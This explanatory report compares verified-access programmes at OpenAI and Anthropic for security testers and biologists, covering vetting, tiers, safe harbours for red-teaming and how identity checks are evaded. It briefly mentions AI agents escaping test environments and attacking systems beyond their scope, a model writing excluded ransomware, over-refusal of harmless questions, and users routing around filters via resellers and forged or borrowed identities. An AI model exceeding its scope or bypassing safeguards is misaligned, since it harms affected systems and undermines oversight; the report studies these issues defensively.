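| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
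| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue user must therefore choose between OpenAI's newest models with ordinary safeguards and older ones with looser safeguards. At Anthropic, the lowest tier includes the newest Mythos model but permits fewer tasks.

After an organisation is approved for Daybreak, an administrator must enable it for particular users or projects, and someone must then turn it on for each request that needs it. A programmer who forgets to turn it on will get refusals despite being approved. The benefit is that the organisation's routine traffic keeps its standard safeguards, so a hijacked customer service bot, for example, would not gain hacking abilities.

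Members may not resell Daybreak, pass requests through it for others, or build it into a product for customers. Without this rule, one verified company could give access to thousands of people OpenAI had never checked. Security companies that want to serve customers can apply to a separate partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that can integrate OpenAI's tools into their own products this way.

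Vetting users does not address the risk that the model itself will exceed its instructions. For example, an AI agent testing one server might attack another that its user never mentioned. After several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also made it more cautious about users' intentions.

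In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described leading AI companies as converging on a strategy of selective access, citing the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clear whether Google or other developers offer comparable tiers.

### Why verified status differs from a typed claim

The student defenders described earlier got more refusals when they typed that they were authorised. Verified status avoids this problem because the provider checks the applicant's documents once, outside the conversation, and records the result against an account. When a request arrives, the provider's system identifies the account from its login or key, looks up its permissions and applies the matching safeguards. To use Daybreak through OpenAI's API, for instance, a developer must send the request from an approved project and select the tier in a separate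 setting. Claiming to have Daybreak Red in a prompt doesn't grant access to it.

In an example that OpenAI published in May, a prompt asked the model to run an exploit against a live website and gave only the site's address. With ordinary verified access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, built a tool to attack the site and tested it on a local copy. Nothing in the prompt showed that the site's owner had agreed, but GPT-5.5-Cyber helped because OpenAI had already decided to trust the account.

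The decision to trust an account is also the main weakness of this method. Verification can establish that someone is a penetration tester, but not that a particular client hired her to attack a particular server. Both companies make authorisation a condition of use, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The model usually can't check whether a test was authorised. But a verified user who breaks the rule risks losing a status that took effort to acquire, whereas an unverified user who types a false claim can try again.

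In Anthropic's programme, a request is forbidden in every tier if the user states a malicious purpose, even if that user is verified. Stating a good purpose doesn't move anyone up a tier. This is sensible because attackers have a strong reason to falsely claim good intentions, but almost no reason to falsely claim bad ones.

### Three applicants

A bug bounty hunter who works alone, earning rewards by reporting flaws to software companies, can apply only for Defense Access at Anthropic. She submits her passport and a description of her work, and should hear back in about two days. Her independent research needs no further approval as long as she follows each bounty programme's rules. Claude can help her confirm that a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires the Red Team tier. That could be a problem when a company wants proof of what an attacker could do with the flaw.

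The older, single-level programme seems to have been broader in this respect. According to a September 2026 approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work would no longer be blocked by default for the recipient. The hunter now gets the stronger Mythos models, but her tier no longer lists penetration testing.

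At OpenAI she can apply for Blue if she is at least 18, has an eligible paid plan and lives in a supported region. She also needs a physical security key, a small device for signing in. A passkey stored on her phone doesn't count. If she loses access by switching off the required account security, she has to verify her identity again. Support staff cannot overturn a failed check or explain why it failed. Some individual Blue users lost access after OpenAI found an error in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

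Now take a penetration testing firm with six employees. It needs Anthropic's Red Team tier, which is available only to customers with an Enterprise or API account. One strong credential in the firm's name is enough evidence of its profession, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without one, the firm needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
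- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A skilled firm founded six months ago would fail the first of these. An older firm that passes still can't use Claude for its clients, because the tiers cover only internal work. It has to apply separately for a "managed service", in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only finished results the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week, so the two reviews would take about three weeks if done one after the other. Each additional service needs its own approval, and serving clients without approval is grounds for removal.

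OpenAI's process looks simpler for this firm but less predictable. The firm would apply for Red, and OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities, intended work and identity, but OpenAI does not publish a list of sufficient certificates. Daybreak's rules allow members to test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, so the firm's staff could apparently use Daybreak on a client's network, provided the client never gets access to it. However, the rules also exclude "customer-facing workflows", so a cautious firm would first ask OpenAI whether this use is allowed.

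A large bank's red team has the easiest time proving its profession. For Anthropic's Red Team tier, it can submit the cybersecurity section of the bank's annual report or a current security certificate to show that the bank has a security programme. It also names the team and its leader, gives the approximate headcount, and provides evidence such as staff certificates or a redacted test report. If the bank counts as critical infrastructure, the team adds the bank's listing in a sector registry. Like the virologist's credentials, much of this paperwork already exists, in this case for auditors and regulators.

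Since the bank is testing its own systems, it doesn't need the second approval. It has to stay within the limit of 75 users, which includes every administrator of its account on Anthropic's developer console. If it goes over, all of its workspaces lose access until the number falls. Running a bank does not qualify the team for the Specialized tier, which would be relevant only if the team tested something like the infrastructure for transfers between banks. If the bank hires outside testers, their firm has to apply separately.

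At OpenAI, the same team would apply for Red and, if approved, could use GPT-5.6 Cyber as soon as an administrator enabled it. GPT-6 Cyber would need another approval and a list of the network addresses the bank will connect from. If OpenAI has agreed to retain none of the bank's data, the bank must also set up a feature called Private Safety Processing.

The table compares the burdens of the two schemes in late 2026.

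| Burden | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Photo ID for individuals; published lists of accepted evidence for red teams and testing firms | Identity check for individuals; organisations answer questions about their work, with no published list of sufficient evidence |
| Delay | Targets of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team; about a week more for client services | No published target; administrators and users must then switch access on |
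| Privacy | Data retention compulsory unless the organisation has an exemption | Existing retention settings continue, but approval does not include a no-retention agreement |
| Eligibility | Individuals limited to Defense; extra caution about some countries' legal environments and about firms serving military or police customers | Individuals limited to Blue; adults in supported regions only |
| Account security | Strict controls on sign-in, and on devices and staff in the higher tiers | Physical security key for individuals; further checks for GPT-6 Cyber |

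The hunter has the least paperwork but also gets the least access, and the small firm probably faces the heaviest burden relative to its size. An attacker posing as the hunter would need a convincing identity and a hardware key or rotating login codes, and would gain less than from the higher tiers. An attacker posing as the firm would need a company history, certified staff and client references. The burden therefore grows with the danger of the access granted, but it is nearly as heavy for honest newcomers without a track record as for impostors.

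### What the companies have published

OpenAI's April figures give a rough idea of the size of its programme, but the number of approved members doesn't show how many honest applicants OpenAI turned away. Anthropic admits that its Red Team reviews are running late, which suggests strong demand. Neither company's help pages give the number of applications, the share approved, or the results by type of applicant. With those figures, outsiders could see whether small firms fail verification more often than banks.

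Both companies warn that approved users will still have some requests refused. The closest thing to a measurement is OpenAI's August test, in which GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests and the newer model completed 95.0%. Members of the highest tier who used GPT-5.5-Cyber could therefore expect frequent refusals on such work, as security researchers had complained. But OpenAI chose the test prompts, so the completion rate for a member's real work might be higher or lower.

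Information about misuse by approved users would be even more valuable, because a programme that vets applicants too loosely could also approve them quickly and rarely refuse them. Anthropic says it retains data partly to detect such misuse, and OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, but their help pages do not report how many members they have caught or removed. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can show what a dishonest member could do with the model, but not how many dishonest people passed the identity check.

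## How can researchers get capabilities that are closed to the public?

The cybersecurity tiers are a form of structured access, which means letting people use a model under controlled conditions without giving them a copy. Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured Access* (2022). AI developers had mostly debated whether to publish the code, the trained model or only a paper about it. Publishing a model is hard to undo, because anyone with a copy can keep using it for any purpose. Shevlane suggested that developers instead keep control of the model, so that they can allow safe uses and block dangerous ones.

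To give researchers capabilities that are closed to the public, a developer has to limit what people do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it to escape those limits. Shevlane argued that both are easier when the model runs in the cloud than when it runs on users' own hardware. In the cloud, the developer can also withdraw one user's permission without affecting anyone else.

Under structured access, the developer decides who may do research. Some researchers use a model as a scientific tool, such as a virologist who wants answers about viruses. Others study the model itself, perhaps to find out how easily its filters fail, and may not need the answers. Turning off the filters helps the virologist but would ruin an experiment that tests the filters.

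### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

OpenAI's main offer to biologists is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models specialised for biology and drug discovery. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified business customers in the United States, and a September update extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

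OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, as it stood in November 2026, describes two tiers of access. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes more permissive or newer models. One of these, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations. An organisation with Discovery access must pass another review to get Research access.

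OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, even though Research covers riskier work. OpenAI gives no reason, but it may trust Research organisations more because they have passed the extra review. If so, preventing misuse in the Research tier depends heavily on that review and on how well employers supervise their staff.

Before a scientist can get access, someone with authority to represent her organisation has to verify the organisation and describe the research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and activates the service. Someone then has to give the scientist permission to use the model. API access, which lets her own programs call the model, needs separate approval. A colleague's approval may not cover her, because having an email address at the same university does not give one lab another lab's access.

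Labs at US universities without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement can use the Rosalind Academic Plan. The lab's principal investigator applies and controls members' access. Seats are free, which helps labs with small budgets, but the plan excludes the API. OpenAI's enterprise privacy and security arrangements do not automatically apply, so a lab with patient data may have to do more of its own checks. A university lab in Kenya or Brazil would need an Enterprise or Business agreement, even if it had strong credentials.

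How much an excluded scientist loses depends on her work. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as searching databases and designing protocols, OpenAI reported that the first GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. By this measure, a scientist limited to GPT-5.4 would have lost nothing on the other five. The loss could be much larger for other work. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested GPT-Rosalind on predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do and on generating new ones. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at prediction and around the 84th at generation. Counting only the best of ten overstates the model's typical performance, though a scientist who can test ten suggestions in her lab might also need only one to work.

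OpenAI also loosens the safeguards on its general-purpose models for some institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, updated in November 2026, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. Applicants must already have a service agreement and request an application from their account representative, so a researcher whose employer is not a customer has no representative to ask.

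A separate form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, accepts applications from organisations without an OpenAI account. Its broad list of approved uses includes vaccine development, public health, regulatory work and supervised teaching. A student could therefore benefit if her university applied, but she could not apply herself.

### Paying for defence against disease

Most access programmes try to burden honest users less. OpenAI's biodefence programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, also subsidises them. OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind and supports their work on tools against epidemics and biological attacks. Developers from any country can apply. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied bodies with public health or biodefence missions.

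One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens orders for custom synthetic DNA to stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Fourth Eon examines what a sequence would do, because a new design might not resemble any known threat. Another participant, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, wants to speed up vaccine development during outbreaks.

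Such work can reduce harm even from people who never use an OpenAI model. Better screening could stop a dangerous DNA order whether the buyer got the design from GPT-Rosalind, an open-weight model or a textbook. Switching to another source therefore weakens this approach less than it weakens a filter on one model. But OpenAI has described the projects and their aims but not their results, and a screening tool can't stop orders until DNA suppliers adopt it.

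### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's earlier support for scientists mostly made its models cheaper to use. Its AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits, but only for Anthropic's standard models. In August 2026, Anthropic offered subscriptions for scientists, with an initial 10,000 seats, to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions. Fable 5 could still pass a virologist's questions to a weaker model even if she had a free subscription. In July, however, Anthropic (2026) invited applications for grants to study rare diseases and said that projects blocked by the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

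In September, Anthropic announced that it had developed a biology access programme with the US government and would soon open enrolment. By 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so successful applicants have some safeguards lifted but don't get a model with more biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind, by contrast, has both special training and special permissions.

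The Life Sciences Verification Program reportedly offers a standard grant, which covers a team for a year, and a project grant, which covers one project for six months and lifts the biology safeguards. If so, Anthropic keeps at least some of those safeguards in place for teams with the standard grant, and a team that needs them lifted has to explain a specific project.

### Vetting a person, an institution or a project

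An individual researcher is the easiest thing for a provider to check. The provider can confirm a scientist's identity and publications once, and she can keep her access when she changes jobs. But the provider learns little from this check about whether her new laboratory is secure or what she plans to do there.

Vetting an institution moves much of the work from the provider to the institution. OpenAI asks about the institution's misconduct policies and reporting channels, its controls on insiders, such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who monitors use of the programme. The institution must also report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. A drug company probably has staff to do this already. A start-up with five scientists may have to ask one of them to monitor the others, and an independent scientist has no institution to vouch for her.

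When a provider grants an institution access based on its reputation, a malicious employee gets the same permissions as his colleagues until someone notices what he is doing.

Project review gives the provider the best indication of what someone will do with the answers. It can distinguish a vaccine project from an attempt to make the same virus spread more easily, even within one laboratory. It also demands the most from both sides, because scientists have to reveal unpublished plans and the provider needs reviewers who understand them. Research is also hard to describe in advance. If a rare disease project turns out to depend on a viral protein, the team may have to stop and ask for broader permission. An impostor with a well-written proposal could pass, so the provider still needs to check the people behind it.

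### Blocking a request or reviewing it later

After approving a researcher, a provider can keep blocking the riskiest requests, or it can answer them and check the logs for misuse. Mistaken blocks deny honest scientists answers they need. Reviewing logs avoids those interruptions but reduces scientists' privacy, and their questions may reveal an unpatented drug or an unpublished result. Log review also exposes the public to more risk, because closing an account after finding misuse doesn't take back the answers already given.

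Delayed review is probably more useful in biology than in cybersecurity. An intruder can run an exploit minutes after a model writes it, but someone who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials, grow it and test it, which usually takes weeks or months. If a reviewer notices the conversation on the second day, there may still be time to alert the police. This advantage is lost if nobody reads the logs promptly or if the user needed only one last answer.

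OpenAI's special access programme immediately blocks help with weapons, but it allows detailed answers on dual-use subjects and monitors for abuse. This makes sense when few honest scientists need what remains blocked, though a team developing an antidote to a weapon might need it.

### Renewal and liability

Short access grants limit how long a mistaken approval can last, but they add paperwork. Suppose a laboratory runs four projects for three years. It needs three approvals if each grant covers the whole team for a year, but 24 if each covers one project for six months. If each application takes ten hours to prepare, the laboratory spends 240 hours on applications instead of 30, and the provider has eight times as many to read.

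A shorter grant means an earlier review when a project changes direction. If the change comes at a random time, the next renewal is on average three months away with a six-month grant and six months away with a yearly one. A provider could get some of this benefit with less effort by requiring teams to report changes. OpenAI's biology terms require this, but only honest teams can be relied on to comply. A short renewal form for unchanged projects would also help, as long as a late decision doesn't interrupt an experiment.

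Under OpenAI's terms for biology research, a customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the customer's access in violation of the rules. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt. OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

This gives an institution a strong reason to supervise its scientists, which may help because a lab head sees things that an AI company cannot. It may also lead university lawyers to refuse the terms or limit access to a few senior staff. Honest junior researchers would then go without access, and OpenAI's refusal statistics would not show it. For the worst harms, the promise is worth little because no university could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The clause therefore can't replace vetting, even if it lowers the provider's legal risk.

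### Matching biological risk to access

BioTIER's three sets of prompts, described earlier, double as recommendations on who should get which kinds of biological help. Besides the public and verified researchers, Marshall and colleagues provide for a third group, biosecurity evaluators:

| Subject | Public | Verified researchers | Biosecurity evaluators who pass deeper vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
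| Catastrophe avoidance, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading DNA screening | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, to test what dangerous abilities a model still has |
| Dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods of virus engineering | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Related biology, including basic facts about dangerous subjects | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The researchers want the dangerous top category to be narrow, so that strict rules affect only a tiny part of biology. They also recommend removing that category's material from training data. A developer can turn off refusals for a trusted user in seconds, but that won't give the user knowledge the model never learned. Removing the material therefore protects against stolen accounts and dishonest insiders, but it also makes the model less useful to even the most trusted defenders.

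A company that screens DNA orders, such as Fourth Eon, has good reason to ask how a customer might disguise a dangerous order, but BioTIER places detailed guidance on evading screening in its top category. The company would therefore need the deeper vetting, not just an ordinary researcher's permission, and the recommendation would have to cover people who build defences as well as those who evaluate models.

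BioTIER also labels prompts about select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that governments regulate especially strictly. A provider could use these labels to answer a verified researcher's questions about virus engineering in general but ask for more evidence before discussing a listed virus. For US laboratories, that evidence could be the government registration they already need to possess such agents. Most virologists would then face no extra check, and most of those who did would already have the required documents.

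Marshall and colleagues also want developers to set the same limits. Otherwise, a malicious user can take each question to whichever company answers it, a practice they call "safeguard arbitrage". Four leading closed models together still answered about 60% of BioTIER's risky prompts. Common rules would also help honest scientists if companies accepted each other's verification, but any mistake in the rules would affect every company. Nobody has yet tested whether the recommended levels suit working biologists, since BioTIER measures how models respond to written prompts.

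### What researchers who study models need

People who test AI models have different needs depending on what they are testing:

- Someone measuring a model's dangerous abilities needs fewer refusals, because a refusal hides what the model could have done.
- Someone testing the safeguards needs them switched on, but also needs assurance that the company won't ban her for attacking them.
- Someone investigating why a model behaves as it does needs deeper access than a chat window provides.

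For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers about what they could not do with the access companies gave them. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with features that ordinary customers rarely need. It would let researchers see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, change how the model chooses among them, train the model further, and compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size or training.

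Another recommendation was for companies to keep model versions stable and reveal more about the models behind their services. BioTIER, for example, could trace Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump in refusals to an outside filter because Google's API reported it. If a company changed a model without disclosing it, an outsider could not repeat an earlier experiment or explain why the result had changed.

Deeper access also lets an impostor do more harm. If he were allowed to train a model further, he could try to remove its refusals, and detailed outputs could help a competitor copy it. But much of this research doesn't require a model with the most dangerous knowledge. A researcher studying how refusals work could use a version trained without hazardous biology, which would reduce the risk without making her wait for a long background check.

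### Safe harbours

Testing a safeguard can look like attacking it. Running BioTIER's 398 risky prompts ten times each means sending 3,980 requests that the provider wants its model to refuse. An automated monitor could easily mistake these for a criminal's attempt to get past the filter, and the provider might ban the researcher and end the study before the researcher could explain.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that companies' terms of service and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. The paper proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to take legal action over such research if it followed their rules for disclosing flaws. It also proposed a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers who met the same condition from account suspension.

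Attackers would call themselves researchers, so a typed claim should not be enough, for the same reasons as in cybersecurity. A duty to disclose flaws separates the two groups fairly well. A researcher usually wants to report the flaw and publish her findings, so the duty burdens her little, while an attacker who reports his jailbreak helps the company block it. He could still report a minor flaw as cover and keep a better one, so the protection should depend on everything he did with the account.

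A legal promise is also easier to make safe than a technical one, because the company can decide afterwards whether the research was in good faith, whereas an account has to stay open during the testing. Longpre and co-authors suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or could give reasons for suspensions and offer a fair way to appeal. Outside approval would reduce a company's power to exclude its critics, but the outside body would have to do the vetting, and researchers without an affiliation might again struggle to get in. Neither promise requires the company to loosen its filters, so an impostor could make more attempts to get past them but wouldn't find it any easier.

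A company can offer researchers a safe harbour by promising not to sue them, but that promise doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties whose data a test exposed.

### What companies offer people who test their models

Anthropic gives its deepest access to a few chosen organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, whose researchers created BioTIER. Anthropic works this way because some safety evidence would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets if published.

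This goes beyond a research API in some respects, since people inside a company can learn how it makes decisions as well as how its model behaves. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but it still chooses which evaluators to let in. Longpre and co-authors had criticised company-run access programmes on similar grounds, as too narrow and not independent enough to replace research that doesn't require a company's invitation.

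Outsiders without an invitation can report flaws. Anthropic has a public disclosure policy and runs bug bounties, including some for weaknesses in its classifiers. From 20 April to 11 September 2026, it ran bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the results with those of its own automated attack system. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the participants combined, and in October Anthropic declared that goal met.

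If automated testing is that good, Anthropic can check its filters more often without waiting for volunteers. Outside testers remain useful for questions the company has not asked. For example, these jailbreak bounties pay people for getting harmful answers past a filter, but they don't pay a biologist for showing that the same filter blocks hundreds of harmless questions, which is also a flaw.

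## Whom does identity verification wrongly admit or shut out?

The access programmes for defenders and researchers all check who an applicant is. The provider wants to know the applicant's intent, and identity is only evidence of that. A check can therefore admit someone malicious or shut out someone honest.

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people apply for access to a model's hacking abilities, 100 of them malicious, and a check passes 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. The check admits 10 malicious people along with about 90,000 honest ones, so the share of malicious users falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000, and passing is fairly good evidence of honesty. But the check also turns away 9,990 honest people, or 111 for each malicious person it stops, so failing is only weak evidence of bad intent.

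### Five biologists' projects

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | How the user reached Claude | What Claude did | Evidence about the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
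| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immunity | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, which disguised their location | Blocked the grant application, but later helped edit research papers | Civilian researchers, but a military institute would host the work |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A rented US server and an anonymous email address | Helped to plan experiments and analyse data, using only older, weaker models | A credible institution; the work could also give early warning of a natural pandemic |
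| Finding how poxviruses disable immune defences | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The plan was to weaken the virus by deleting a gene |
| Designing new molecules from animal venoms | Evaded the regional block | Helped to build a catalogue and a design tool | The stated goal was painkillers and other drugs, but some targets cause paralysis |
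| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Evaded the regional block | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly framed as therapy, but the user told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague |

Anthropic established that these users had bypassed its regional block and that some had obscured their work, but not that any of them wanted to make a weapon. It describes them as working scientists and says it does not assert that they intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, uncertainty about their aims was one reason for withholding names. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* overstates this evidence.

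Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude for any purpose. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is more suspicious, though a scientist might also make it to protect unpublished or classified defensive work.

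Anthropic does not report that any of the five users had passed an identity check. They gained access by avoiding checks, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often verification fails. Requiring a passport and an employer's name would probably have excluded most of them because of where they worked. If the same virologists had worked in a supported country, their credentials would have counted in their favour, since proof of profession keeps out novices and they were experts.

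A scientist with honest intentions can work for a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Any of them could have passed an interview about their intentions, so a provider would have learned more by investigating the institution than the person.

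Anthropic concludes that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably infer intent from technical requests. The last three cases support the claim about classifiers, which allowed that work by design, but they are much weaker evidence that verification would do better. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

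### Borrowed identities and real professionals

Buyers in China can get around identity checks by using "transfer stations", services that forward their requests to Claude through accounts registered abroad. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some merchants register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and the transfer station sells the access, often for a tenth of the official price. Customers include professors, students and hobbyists. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

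In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Sellers responded by using forged documents and recruiting real people to pass the check. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents look for recruits in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. In November, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) also described a trade in synthetic documents and stand-in account holders. A stand-in's passport and face are genuine, so a better forgery detector would not catch her. She also takes on risks that the real user avoids, because others can reuse her face for fraud and investigators will find her name on the account.

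Thieves can skip the check by stealing the account of someone who has passed it. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, had stolen AI API keys during their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had expired after seven days, as Anthropic requires in its cybersecurity tiers, they would have had to steal another to continue.

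Fake businesses can also be convincing. One user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer claimed to be an equipment maker in the US defence sector while drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon. Checking a company register might have exposed that claim, but it would not expose a properly registered shell company. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office created a sham company and, within 28 days, obtained a federal licence to buy radioactive material. They abandoned a second application, in Maryland, after learning that an official would visit their premises. Site visits are good at detecting front companies, but they are slow, and an honest one-person firm may have no premises to inspect.

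Some attackers have a profession that identity verification is meant to admit. In December 2025, two Americans who had worked in incident response and ransomware negotiation pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks, according to the US Department of Justice. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If so, he had a public record that a provider might accept as proof of good faith. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

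A provider therefore needs limits on what approved users can do. In April 2026, the security tester Helton reported that Anthropic had approved him for its Cyber Verification Program within a few days (Helton 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). His approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some for him. Helton is an honest tester, so admitting him was correct. The failure was in the safeguards that should have still applied after approval. His evidence is one screenshot from one account, with no comparison to an unverified account and no test of whether the code worked. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the programme.

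### Honest people who fail the check

According to Meduza's November summary in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's regional rules bar anyone in an unsupported country, such as Russia or China, from using Claude. The rules also exclude companies registered there, their employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by people or organisations from those countries. A programmer in Berlin can therefore lose access because her employer is registered in Russia.

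Citizenship is not on that list, but some users believe it counts against them. In October 2026, a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, wrote that Anthropic had suspended his account immediately after he uploaded his passport. He had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Russian passport holders in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), and one user elsewhere said his appeal had failed. Some Chinese passport holders had passed, though.

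These complaints do not show that Anthropic bans people for their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence of this, and Anthropic had not addressed the complaints. The company may have seen other signs, such as earlier use from inside Russia. The user in Georgia received a letter saying only that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of a violation, so he could not tell which fact to correct if the ban was a mistake.

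Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* does not accept expired documents, temporary paper IDs, student cards, employee badges or digital driving licences. These limits make forgery harder, but they also shut out a refugee with temporary papers or someone whose passport has expired.

Independent researchers and new testing firms can pass the identity check and still fail to qualify for the higher cybersecurity tiers. New firms may struggle to win clients without the tools, which makes it hard to supply proof of past work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. That helps someone who uploaded the wrong document, but not a new firm that lacks a year of history.

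Anonymity matters to people such as a researcher who publishes security flaws under a pseudonym or a dissident who studies her government's spyware. Anthropic says that Persona, the company that runs its identity checks, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic does not train on them and shares them with outsiders only when the law requires it. These protections are reasonable for most users, but the dissident may fear a legal demand or a breach, and no promise from the provider removes either risk. Other users, such as a hospital investigating an intrusion into patient records, can prove their identity but cannot let Anthropic retain their data. An exemption from retention would solve this, but a small clinic is less likely than a large hospital group to have negotiated one.

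Shutting people out also creates customers for the resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces part of this market to legitimate academic demand from researchers in restricted regions and students who cannot afford official prices. These buyers may not get the model they pay for. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% through Google's official service. A reseller can also record every prompt and answer. Honest scientists thus lose money, privacy and accuracy because of the exclusion, and their purchases help fund a market that malicious users can also use.

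### When the rule was nationality

On 12 June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order also applied to Mythos 5, which Anthropic suspended too.

A rule meant to exclude foreigners also excluded Americans for almost three weeks. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to that model the next day.

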